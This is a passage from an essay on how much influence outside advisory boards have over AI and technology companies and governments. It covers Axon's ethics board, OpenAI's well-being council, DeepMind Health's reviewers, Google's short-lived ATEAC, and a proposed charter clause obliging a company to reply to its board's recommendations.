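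Whether a government seems to have followed advice can also depend on when someone checks. In 1988 a government panel voted 17–4 that federal money could support research on transplanting fetal tissue, with safeguards. The administration ignored the panel, so a count made in 1990 would have recorded its advice as not followed. In January 1993 Bill Clinton lifted the moratorium on this funding and told officials to base their guidelines on the panel's report.

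*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers 289 processes with randomly selected members across several countries, but has information on follow-through for only 55. In 42 of these 55 (76%), authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That share may be too high for the full set, because organisers probably find it easier to report follow-through when there was some. Across all 289 processes, the share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 234 reached that level, to 96%, if all of them did.

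Joan Font and colleagues avoided some of this problem in 2018 by following 571 individual proposals from public consultations in Spanish towns and cities. Local governments were less likely to carry out proposals that cost more or challenged existing policy. A board may therefore have a high uptake rate simply because it asked for cheap things.

The Institute of Medicine compared judging an ethics body to scoring a dive, in which harder attempts should earn more points. It also warned against judging every report by whether a law followed, since some reports aim to educate people. Researchers measuring how often an AI company follows advice could use the French categories and record the difficulty of each recommendation separately. They should not combine everything into a single percentage.

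### A draft duty to reply for an AI company

One practical model is the US law that gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The board keeps a public record of each recommendation and decides whether the response was acceptable. Because the board is permanent, officials can't wait for it to close, as the health department did with the National Commission.

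An AI company could put something like this in its advisory board's charter:

> The company will answer each numbered recommendation that a majority of the board, or any three members, submits in writing. It will publish the recommendation and its answer within 45 days. If the recommendation concerns an unreleased model, the company will answer the board before release and publish both texts on the day of release. The answer will say whether the company accepts the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It will also say what the company had already decided to do, give a date and a responsible person for each action, and give reasons for each refusal. The chief executive will sign the answer, and the governing board will discuss any refusal that concerns a severe risk. The company may withhold from the public only personal information, trade secrets and details that would help someone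 cause harm. It will give the board the full answer and tell the public what kind of information it has withheld. If the board closes, these duties will continue for every unanswered recommendation.

Letting any three members require a reply from the company protects a minority with a good objection. Members might also use this power to pester the company, so a smaller board could require a larger share of them to agree. The board would have to make specific, numbered recommendations, because the company can't accept or refuse a vague call for greater care.

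The 45 days are a guess at what is reasonable. The health secretary's eight months would be too long for a company that may release several models in that time. The rule on unreleased models would make the company decide on its reasons for refusing a recommendation before it knew how the release had gone. The board still wouldn't have a veto, because the company could refuse the recommendation and release the model an hour later.

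The chief executive should sign the company's reply to the board because the person with the power to act on advice should take responsibility for rejecting it. In 1974 the U.S. Congress placed the duty to reply on the secretary, not on the officials who drafted his replies. It also required federal agencies to give the National Commission the information it asked for, but forbade the commission to disclose trade secrets. An AI company could adopt the same arrangement, though it would need to define trade secrets narrowly so that embarrassing test results don't qualify merely because they would interest a rival.

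The statement of what the company had already decided is the most unusual part of the draft, and the easiest to fake. A company could claim that it had always meant to do something sensible, or hide an earlier plan so that it appears to be listening. Giving the board a dated summary of its plans before asking for advice would make both harder. The board would also have a baseline to compare with the company's final decision, which the studies of the FDA lacked.

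A duty to answer advice works only if someone checks the answers. The board should keep a public list of its recommendations and mark each as open, completed or refused. If the company closes the board, an outside host such as a university could take over the list. OpenAI answered the independent mathematicians within a week, so a company can reply quickly when it wants to. But it had no duty to answer, and it chose which points to address.

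### Paperwork and timid advice

Many people who have worked in a large organisation will suspect that a duty to reply produces replies but seldom changes decisions. Because a written refusal could be used in court after an accident, lawyers will draft the replies and prefer wording that commits the company to nothing. If a board sent 149 recommendations, as the French convention did, a small company's safety staff would spend much of their time answering them instead of testing models.

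The charter can reduce this burden by limiting the board to perhaps ten recommendations a year that require a full answer. It could also let the board return an evasive reply once, with a public note on what is missing. Some replies will still be empty, but even a poor reply gives employees and journalists a statement to compare with what the company does later. The Ethics Advisory Board got no statement, and research stalled for years.

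Timid advice is the more serious danger, because nobody outside the board would notice it. Members who want to look effective may ask only for things the company is already willing to do, especially if the board advertises its success rate, as Meta's Oversight Board does. The need for members to agree can also make advice timid. The President's Commission agreed on ethical principles for access to health care, but critics described in the Institute of Medicine's review thought the principles too abstract to match any real option for reform and concluded that they had almost no effect on the debate.

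A duty to reply could also make members bolder, since the company would have to publicly defend rejecting a proposal. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger. A company that wants frank advice can at least avoid rewarding timidity by never using the acceptance rate to decide whether members keep their seats. It should also let the board publish broad reports that require no answer, because the most influential work of the President's Commission required little of any agency. If the company refuses nothing for two years, the members should probably ask for more.

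## When company boards changed decisions and when they were bypassed

Companies rarely publish what they planned before hearing from their advisers, so judging a board's influence means comparing dates, official statements and leaks. There is enough of this evidence to attempt a judgment on three boards: Axon's AI Ethics Board, OpenAI's well-being council, and the independent reviewers of DeepMind Health, which made software for British hospitals.

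### Axon's pause on face recognition

Axon, the Taser maker and dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, set up its ethics board in 2018 and promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Police Magazine. The members were outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They advised against putting face recognition in body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify its use. Axon pledged in June 2019 to follow that advice, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*.

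Axon was also under pressure from civil rights groups, which were campaigning on the issue by the spring of 2018, when the company was exploring real-time face recognition, according to WYSU's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado credits the board with the pause, but also mentions a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice that affected the big technology companies too. The dates weaken the explanation based on the wider debate, because Axon made its pledge a year before Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stepped back from selling face recognition to police in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd.

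Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it has also chosen not to use face recognition on body cameras to proactively identify people. A company could evidently reach a similar decision without Axon's board, though Motorola may have noticed what Axon did. The board still deserves a good share of the credit for Axon's decision, because it made a specific public recommendation and Axon publicly accepted it.

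The pause lasted about six and a half years. In December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of cameras that scan for about 7,000 people on two watch lists, one for people whom police consider dangerous or likely to escape and a smaller one for people with serious warrants. The roughly 50 officers taking part would not learn of matches while on duty, because staff would analyse the results later at the station. Police said they would delete images that matched nobody, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*.

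Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate in the company's laboratory work, and that testing it in real conditions would show what safeguards it needed. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who had chaired the ethics board, had no objection to a pilot in principle, but he criticized Axon for not publishing its evaluations and the police for going ahead without a debate among local lawmakers. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment on the day Axon and the police announced the trial, too late to review it beforehand.

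If the board objected mainly to poor accuracy, Smith can fairly say that he followed its advice by waiting for better accuracy. But Axon concedes that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, and outsiders can't check how much accuracy has improved. The ethics board might have checked this for them, but most of its members had resigned three years earlier.

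### The Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against it, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out the controls a responsible pilot would need.

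A later summary from the Policing Project gives their reasons. The board took seriously the chance that the drone would save lives, and Axon was willing to accept real safeguards. Members wanted a ban on weapons that fire autonomously, attempts to calm a situation before using the drone, and approval from lawmakers before any police force got one. But the majority thought that some police forces don't enforce their own rules, and that officers had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. A research review that the board had commissioned also found mixed evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often.

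On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, for schools and other public places. The board had never reviewed this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told the news outlet *The Markup* that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*).

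*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) gives Smith's reasons. He was "catastrophically disappointed" that police had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and he believed that a drone could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea. Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis but asked why Axon couldn't wait, since it would have nothing ready for a couple of years. Smith's wish for a public debate is reasonable, but he could have consulted 12 board members before starting one.

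Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project. Smith regretted that they had left before the company could address their technical questions. A formal vote had not stopped him from announcing a broader plan within weeks, but Axon halted the project four days after that announcement, amid the resignations and a public row. The board's public criticism and the general alarm about armed drones in schools may have contributed to the halt as much as the resignations did. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because it had no drone to sell.

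Axon's pause on the Taser drone was temporary. By April 2023 the company described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for security forces. In September 2023 a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme but had no product for sale. The company estimated that police could have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. Even a much lower figure would make a serious case for the drone, but Axon didn't share its analysis when The Markup asked about it.

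#### What replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, an undated web page, describes it as an independent body with members from the United States and Britain that reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Its advice on those may well be useful, partly because it comes early. But The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and another undated Axon page lists managing it among an employee's duties. The Markup also found that the council's operating principles weren't on Axon's website and that the old board's reports seemed to be gone, though the site now has the council's 2023 year-end report.

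Which products the council reviews matters more than who sits on it. If Axon chooses the products, it can leave out a plan that members would oppose, and it won't need to break a promise of consultation as it did in 2022.

### OpenAI's council and sexual content

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he did so within hours of OpenAI introducing its well-being council, and without warning his employees. He argued that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Many people would agree that a company shouldn't stop adults from reading or writing legal erotica, but it was harder to know whether OpenAI could tell who was an adult and how a flirtatious chatbot would affect lonely or suicidal users.

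When OpenAI briefed the council on its plan for an adult mode in January 2026, all eight members reportedly opposed it (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). They thought it could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead, and it kept working on the feature after the meeting.

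In early March the company delayed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products, but insisted that the feature was still coming. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. By then there were many reasons to stop:

- **Age checks.** OpenAI's system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million children. A later report put the system's error rate at about 10%.
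- **Training.** Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which engineers found hard to filter out.
- **Staff.** Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and one senior employee reportedly resigned over it, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*.
- **Investors.** Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".
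- **Business focus.** OpenAI announced the closure of its video generator, Sora, in the same week and was moving resources to robotics and software agents.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. It also reports at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. Those lawsuits would have made any company cautious about emotional attachment, whatever its advisers thought.

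Much of this story relies on anonymous sources. Altman made his announcement in public, and a spokesperson confirmed to the *Financial Times* that the feature was "on hold", as Business Today (2026) notes. But the accounts of the council's unanimous opposition, the "suicide coach" remark and the 12% error rate come from a *Wall Street Journal* report on private discussions, and the investors' doubts come from two people whom the *Financial Times* didn't name. Such sources often have a stake in the dispute, and someone who wanted the feature dropped had a motive to pass on the council's most quotable remark.

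The council didn't stop the plan in January. It may have helped to stop it in March, because OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and attachment was one of the council's main worries. Staff who opposed the feature could also have used the council's arguments. But the lawsuits raised the same danger, so the council's influence is uncertain. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026, though OpenAI hasn't promised that the delay will be permanent.

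On a less contentious subject, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council and the company's physician network with work on a "trusted contact" feature. An adult user can name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support. The council may have had real influence here, but OpenAI might have built the feature anyway, since it already notified parents about their teenagers' safety.

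### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded DeepMind Health in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients at risk of kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app.

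DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman appointed nine independent reviewers, led by the former MP Julian Huppert. He said he wanted people who would "yell at us", and he gave them unusually generous terms. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had £50,000 a year, its own secretariat and the right to hire any expert it liked. Members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. They were unpaid, and the panel spent £59,315 in its first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

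In their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers commended DeepMind for publishing its hospital contracts and asked it to publish all future ones. They also urged the company to do much more to explain its links with Google to the public. Their lawyers found that DeepMind had handled the patient records only on the hospital's behalf and hadn't broken its agreements. The day before the report came out, the UK's data protection regulator had ruled that the hospital broke the law. The reviewers then declined to comment further on the hospital's legal duties, which left open whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records.

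The privacy campaign group medConfidential accused DeepMind of using the report as an alibi. That seems unfair on the legal question, because the regulator agreed with the lawyers about DeepMind's role, but a company still gains from a favorable answer to a narrow question. Quartz reported that Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the findings but thought the panel needed a data protection specialist.

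#### Changes the reviewers could point to

By the following summer DeepMind had published two more contracts, hired a specialist in information governance and greatly expanded its work with patients, which the reviewers called the most radical change since their first report. Some of this expansion had causes other than the report. DeepMind (2017) responded to the regulator's ruling by admitting that it hadn't done enough to inform patients, and it had held its first big open event in September 2016, long before the report. A larger programme of interviews and workshops began in August 2017, a month after both the report and the ruling, so the dates can't show which of them prompted it.

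Smaller changes are easier to trace to the reviewers. Consultants they hired found 11 security weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and DeepMind fixed some and planned to fix others. Another consultant criticised a button in the Streams app that asked clinicians "Will you see this person". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reports that DeepMind had replaced the yes-or-no answer with three options, one of which kept an alert in the inbox until someone had dealt with it. There was no public campaign about this button, so the review is by far the most likely cause of the change. The benefit lasted only until Google retired the app in 2021.

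#### The warning about Alphabet

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel also asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google, could order the health unit to break its promises. It recommended finding ways to keep those promises in force despite a change of managers or a decision by the owners. Huppert wanted them in a binding, public form, so they would hold even if Suleyman left (Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018)). He also said DeepMind was doing an excellent job overall.

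In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised clearer explanations of the company's contracts and more varied user groups, but made no commitment on separation from Alphabet. Five months later, in *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. They said patient data would remain under the hospitals' control and Google's experience would help the app reach more people. Both claims may have been true, but the move could still leave patients without the independent reviewers.

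DeepMind confirmed that the panel would end in its existing form. It said that a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. DeepMind could have addressed that concern by adding members from other countries, without ending the panel. After the transfer, Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its hospital contracts as DeepMind had.

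The reviewers had recognised that their budget and complete freedom to publish depended on a company whose owner had promised them nothing. By 2018 they had already lost a little of their independence. They had agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new reviewers. In return, reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, which made the work possible for people whose employers wouldn't donate their time.

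### Delay and lasting change

| Advice | What the company did | Later position | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, 2019: no face recognition on body cameras | Agreed to hold back | Trial in Edmonton in December 2025 | Civil rights campaigns; poor accuracy |
| Axon, May 2022: no Taser-drone pilot | Announced a broader plan for schools, then halted it after nine resignations | Still exploring the idea in 2023 | Public alarm; no product close to sale |
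| OpenAI, January 2026: no sexual content | Continued, then shelved the feature in March | No launch date in September 2026 | Investors, staff, lawsuits, age-check errors, new business priorities |
| DeepMind Health, 2017: publish contracts and involve the public | Did both | Google announced no plan to keep publishing contracts | Press criticism; the regulator's ruling |
| DeepMind Health, 2018: protect promises from Alphabet | Made no commitment | Unit moved to Google; panel closed | Google's plans for its health business |

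These boards seem to have won mostly delays. Delay can be very valuable, since Edmonton's cameras in 2025 presumably made fewer mistakes than they would have in 2019, and a chatbot company that waits may find a better way to recognise children. But a board that treats a pause as a victory may stop watching, and a company can resume a project after the publicity has died down. To guard against this, the board can agree with the company on what evidence would end the pause. In 2019, for example, Axon's board might have asked for a published accuracy standard, measured separately for people with different skin tones. Friedman could then have compared the Edmonton cameras with that standard instead of asking for evaluations he hadn't seen.

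### Resignation as leverage

Advisers who can't block a decision can still resign, and the Axon case shows that this can work. Nine people resigned together and gave their reasons while journalists were already interested in the drones. One person leaving quietly would have had much less effect. Outsiders can't tell whether the two members who have left OpenAI's council did so in protest.

A board can resign only once, and its members then lose their access to the company. The Axon members wrote that they had an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were thinking of making. When they resigned, they lost that view and the right to be consulted when face recognition came back. The company could then replace them with a council on terms it preferred. Some people conclude that advisers should stay and keep arguing, because even an ignored board can inform the public and improve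 the details of a bad plan.

That seems a poor fit for the Axon board, though, because Smith had just broken the promise that made staying useful. Members who accept one broken promise to consult them can expect another. Resigning makes less sense when a company has heard the advice, answered it and decided against it, because people who join an advisory board accept that this can happen. The nine drew this distinction themselves, saying they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before.

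A threat to resign can be better than resigning, because members keep their seats if it works. The threat has to be believable, which is easier for people who don't need the fee or the prestige. It also has to be rare, or the company will start looking for advisers who are less likely to quit.

### Why influence is hard to see

Boards probably have some successes that nobody hears about. If an adviser persuades a company to drop an idea in its first month, there is no product or announcement for outsiders to report on. Employees may also stop proposing things they expect the board to reject. The members who resigned from Axon's board credited their advice with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media, and a success like that can easily stay private. Failures, however, produce open letters and news stories, so a list of famous cases will make boards look weaker than they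 are.

Members' own accounts, by contrast, tend to overstate the board's influence. Members remember what they said in the meeting and see what the company did afterwards, but they usually don't hear about an investor's phone call or a lawyer's warning in between. They have also given their time and lent their names to the company, and would like to think this achieved something. The Axon members had a further reason to emphasise past successes, because they needed to explain why they had stayed for so long. They may still be right about their influence on face recognition, but their word alone isn't enough to establish it.

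Companies' accounts have the same problem. A company facing lawsuits over mental health has a reason to credit its mental health experts, while a chief executive who wants to look decisive may prefer not to mention them. The best evidence of influence is a change that closely matches specific advice nobody else was giving. The Streams button meets this standard, but the shelving of ChatGPT's erotica doesn't, because too many people wanted the same thing. Important decisions usually won't meet it, since regulators, campaigners and investors try to influence them too.

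OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about its council's influence by publishing the January advice and its recorded reasons for the March decision. If OpenAI cited the council's warning about dependence in those records, the members can reasonably claim some credit. If it mentioned only investors and computing costs, the council was probably right about the danger but had little effect on the decision.

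## Backlash, deadlock and the closing of boards

Boards fail for different reasons, and a safeguard against one kind of failure often does not protect against the others. Axon's ethics board and DeepMind Health's reviewers gave plenty of advice before they ended. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in April 2019 before it had met, and a bioethics committee that the US Congress created in 1985 met only twice.

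### Google's nine-day council

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced Google's council on 26 March and named its eight members. Alessandro Acquisti studied privacy at Carnegie Mellon, Joanna Bryson researched AI at the University of Bath, and Luciano Floridi was a philosopher at Oxford. Bubacarr Bah was a mathematician in South Africa and De Kai a computer scientist in Hong Kong. William Burns had been US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran the company Trumbull, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary.

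Gibbens was a contentious choice because Trumbull develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had protested against supplying AI for military drones. James caused far more anger, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019), because Heritage opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people.

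Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing that he didn't believe this was "the right forum" for him, and declined to explain further. On 1 April Google employees published a letter asking the company to remove James. By that evening 855 employees had signed it, and eventually more than 2,300 did, along with over 300 people from outside the company. Google at first planned to keep her, according to a source cited in Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board*, but it closed the whole council on 4 April.

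### For and against a seat for James

The petitioners argued that AI's harms follow old patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about it. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that they pointed to James's tweets against the Equality Act. That bill would have banned discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. The petitioners also rejected Google's defence that James brought "diversity of thought". *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (Boing Boing, 2019) quotes them calling this "a weaponization of the language of diversity". They argued that giving her a seat would imply that her views deserved a place in Google's decisions.

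The council was going to discuss fairness in machine learning, and some AI systems had misidentified transgender people. Transgender employees therefore had a personal reason to care who gave that advice, beyond any objection to having a conservative on the council.

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) made the case for her seat. Heritage depends on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach people. She was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, so the invitation reassured her. She also wanted to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her. She rejected the charge of bigotry, recalling that at 12 she was among the Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that closing the council deprived the other members of the chance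 to question her about her views.

O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that Bryson, a self-described liberal, also thought political diversity on the council made sense, since many of Google's American users are conservatives.

James's position on the Equality Act probably shouldn't have disqualified her. Most Republicans in Congress opposed the bill too, and opposing a law is different from wanting Google's products to treat transgender users worse. But Google made its choice hard to defend by picking the head of an organisation that exists to promote conservative policy and naming nobody from a group that works for transgender people. MIT Technology Review suggested that the council might have been meant to appease Google's critics on the right, since its chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. The timing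 is thin evidence of a motive, but a conservative scholar of technology would have aroused less suspicion.

### Two members who stayed

Floridi hadn't known in advance who else would be on the council. He called the invitation to James "a grave error" and told Google to remove her, according to Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). He stayed anyway, because he thought it would be a poor choice to resign before trying to make a difference. He didn't rule out resigning later, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

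Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, gives the best account of what Google wanted. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and planned to have the council spend a day looking for its faults. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members, so the whole year's work would have taken about four days at most.

Google staff told Bryson they had looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things the company didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and could listen politely and change their minds. Bryson believed Google had put together exactly the council it wanted, and that everyone, including the disadvantaged groups the petitioners wanted to protect, would be less safe without it. Nobody can check that, since the council never met. But Google did lose a day of the council's criticism of a policy that its own staff seemed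 worried about.

Bryson was also disappointed in Google. She had been waiting to see whether the company would stand by its decision or correct it, and found it "incredible" that Google might simply give up.

### What was wrong before anyone saw the names

Walker's announcement gave each member's credentials but not the reasons for choosing them. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its criteria. If Google had published the four criteria that Bryson later described, critics could have asked whether James listens and changes her mind, which is a much better question than whether she is a conservative, and one Google might have been able to answer.

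Google also seems to have done little to find out what its staff would think. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to include them and marginalised people in its discussions of AI. Google should have expected staff to have opinions about an ethics council, since their protests had already led it to give up its military drone contract and 20,000 employees had walked out the previous autumn over its handling of sexual harassment.

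The council's powers were also vague. Walker wrote that it would "consider" Google's hardest problems and provide perspectives to "inform" the company's work. Bryson says nobody meant it to control Google's decisions, and that it wasn't an ethics board at all. Most people thought it was one, so they saw a seat on it as a moral honour. If Google had presented the members as eight outsiders who would spend four days criticising drafts, James's appointment might have seemed less like an endorsement.

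Some critics wanted the council to have more power. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, told MIT Technology Review that such a council needs the authority to reject projects. He may be right, but a veto would have made the fight over James's seat even more bitter.

Better preparation probably wouldn't have satisfied the petitioners, many of whom objected to James herself, but it might have limited the dispute to her seat. Google had no published rule for removing a member, or for protecting one whom its employees disliked, so closing the council was the easiest way to end the dispute.

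### Meta's four advisers

Meta faced the opposite complaint in May 2024, when it appointed four unpaid outsiders to advise its management on AI and other technology. They were Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Tobi Lütke, who runs the shopping platform Shopify; and the investors Nat Friedman and Charlie Songhurst. Duffy notes in *Meta created an AI advisory council that’s composed entirely of White men* that all four were White men in their 30s or 40s.

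Most of the criticism was about demographics, but the group was just as narrow in occupation. All four had made their careers building, running or investing in technology companies, so they were likely to have similar views on how fast Meta should move. None was known mainly for studying the harm AI can do.

In Meta's defence, it had asked for advice on "strategic opportunities related to our technology and product roadmap", which is close to ordinary business consulting. Four successful technology executives are a sensible choice for that, and people don't generally expect business consultants to represent the public. The criticism would have been stronger if Meta had presented the group as its source of ethical advice.

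The group lasted much longer than Google's council, which might persuade a cautious executive that it is safer to appoint people who agree with each other. But within about 14 months, three of its four members had jobs or directorships at Meta, the company they had been advising. Meta (2025) announced in January 2025 that Songhurst would join its governing board, and Collison joined in April, according to Axios' *Meta adds Dina Powell McCormick, Patrick Collison to board* (2025). That summer Friedman joined the company to help lead its new AI laboratory, as ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* reports. Meta presumably valued their advice, and they may be good at their new roles, but an advisory board can lose its outside members this way without any protest.

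### A committee whose appointers couldn't agree

In May 1985 Congress created the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee to study ethical questions in medicine and research. A board of 12 legislators, six from each chamber and six from each party, would choose the committee's 14 members. Congress took almost a year to appoint the legislators, who then took nearly two and a half years to set up the committee, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

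Abortion caused much of the trouble. Hostetler reports in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* that at one point the legislators had agreed on the 12 expert members but not on the two seats for citizens without special expertise. The disagreement held up the committee's study of fetal research. Perhaps the lay seats were harder to fill because both sides can respect an expert's credentials, while a lay candidate's views on abortion may be what stands out most.

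The committee finally started work in September 1988. Its first subjects were genetic engineering, fetal research and the feeding of dying patients. It met twice. Then the legislators deadlocked over abortion, the committee lost access to its money, and its term ran out in 1990, according to *Past Commissions*.

The advisers themselves weren't the problem. The National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* lists members as different as James Bopp, a leading anti-abortion lawyer, and Kenneth Ryan, the obstetrician who had chaired the National Commission in the 1970s. They might also have quarrelled, but they had little opportunity to do so.

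Dividing appointments among several people doesn't have to end in deadlock. In New Jersey, the governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers shared the appointments to a 26-member bioethics commission, which worked from 1985 to 1991, though on easier subjects, such as surrogate motherhood and the definition of death. In Germany, the two bodies that propose members of the Ethics Council don't need each other's agreement, whereas the 12 American legislators had to agree on one list.

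An AI company that lets several outside bodies appoint its advisers should give each body its own seats and a deadline for filling them. If a medical association, for example, hasn't named anyone after 60 days, another appointer could fill the seat for one term. The board should be able to start with, say, two-thirds of its seats filled, so that no appointer can delay it by refusing to choose.

### The board whose absence became a ban

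Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* reports that the US health department's Ethics Advisory Board held hearings around the country on in vitro fertilisation and concluded that research on it could be ethically acceptable. The department disbanded the board in 1980, but still couldn't fund such research until the board had advised on each proposal's "acceptability from an ethical standpoint".

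The rule required a board's advice but not its approval. As worded, it would have let the health secretary fund a study that the board had advised against, but not one that no board had reviewed, so having no board obstructed the research more than a board's opposition could have.

An attempt to revive the board stalled in 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress removed the requirement in June 1993, after 13 years, and scientists began sending in applications that summer. BioWorld reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still hesitated to fund embryo research because it had no guidelines, so it set up another panel to write some. After that panel finished, President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. A board that had kept meeting through the 1980s could have worked out much of this earlier.

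The ban on embryo research came about without an open vote. People who think the research is wrong may be glad of those 13 years, and they might well have won such a vote.

The 1993 law that removed this requirement also set the opposite default for research on transplanting fetal tissue, which can go ahead if there is no ethics board. When the Biden administration stopped convening the fetal tissue board in 2021, a former member complained in National Catholic Register's *Fetal-Tissue Research* that the administration was "jettisoning serious ethical review". The lack of a board had stopped one kind of research and now made another easier because of how the rules had been written years before.

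### New owners and new governments

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. It grew to about 100 outside organisations and experts, who advised the company on matters such as harassment, suicide and child exploitation. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three members resigned, saying publicly that users' safety was declining. Four days later, less than an hour before the remaining members were due to meet Twitter staff, the company emailed them to say it had dissolved the council. It wrote that the council wasn't the best structure for bringing in outside views.

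A new owner may reasonably want new advisers. Musk thought Twitter's old management had suppressed too much legitimate speech and done too little about child exploitation, and the council had advised that management for years. But he could have waited an hour and let the council meet with his staff before closing it. Even if the members disagreed with him about speech, they might have had useful advice for his staff about suicide or child abuse.

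The US Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under President Biden. Its 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil rights leaders. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, for using AI safely in services such as electricity and water. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department's acting head cited the misuse of resources and ended all memberships of its advisory committees, leaving the AI board with no members.

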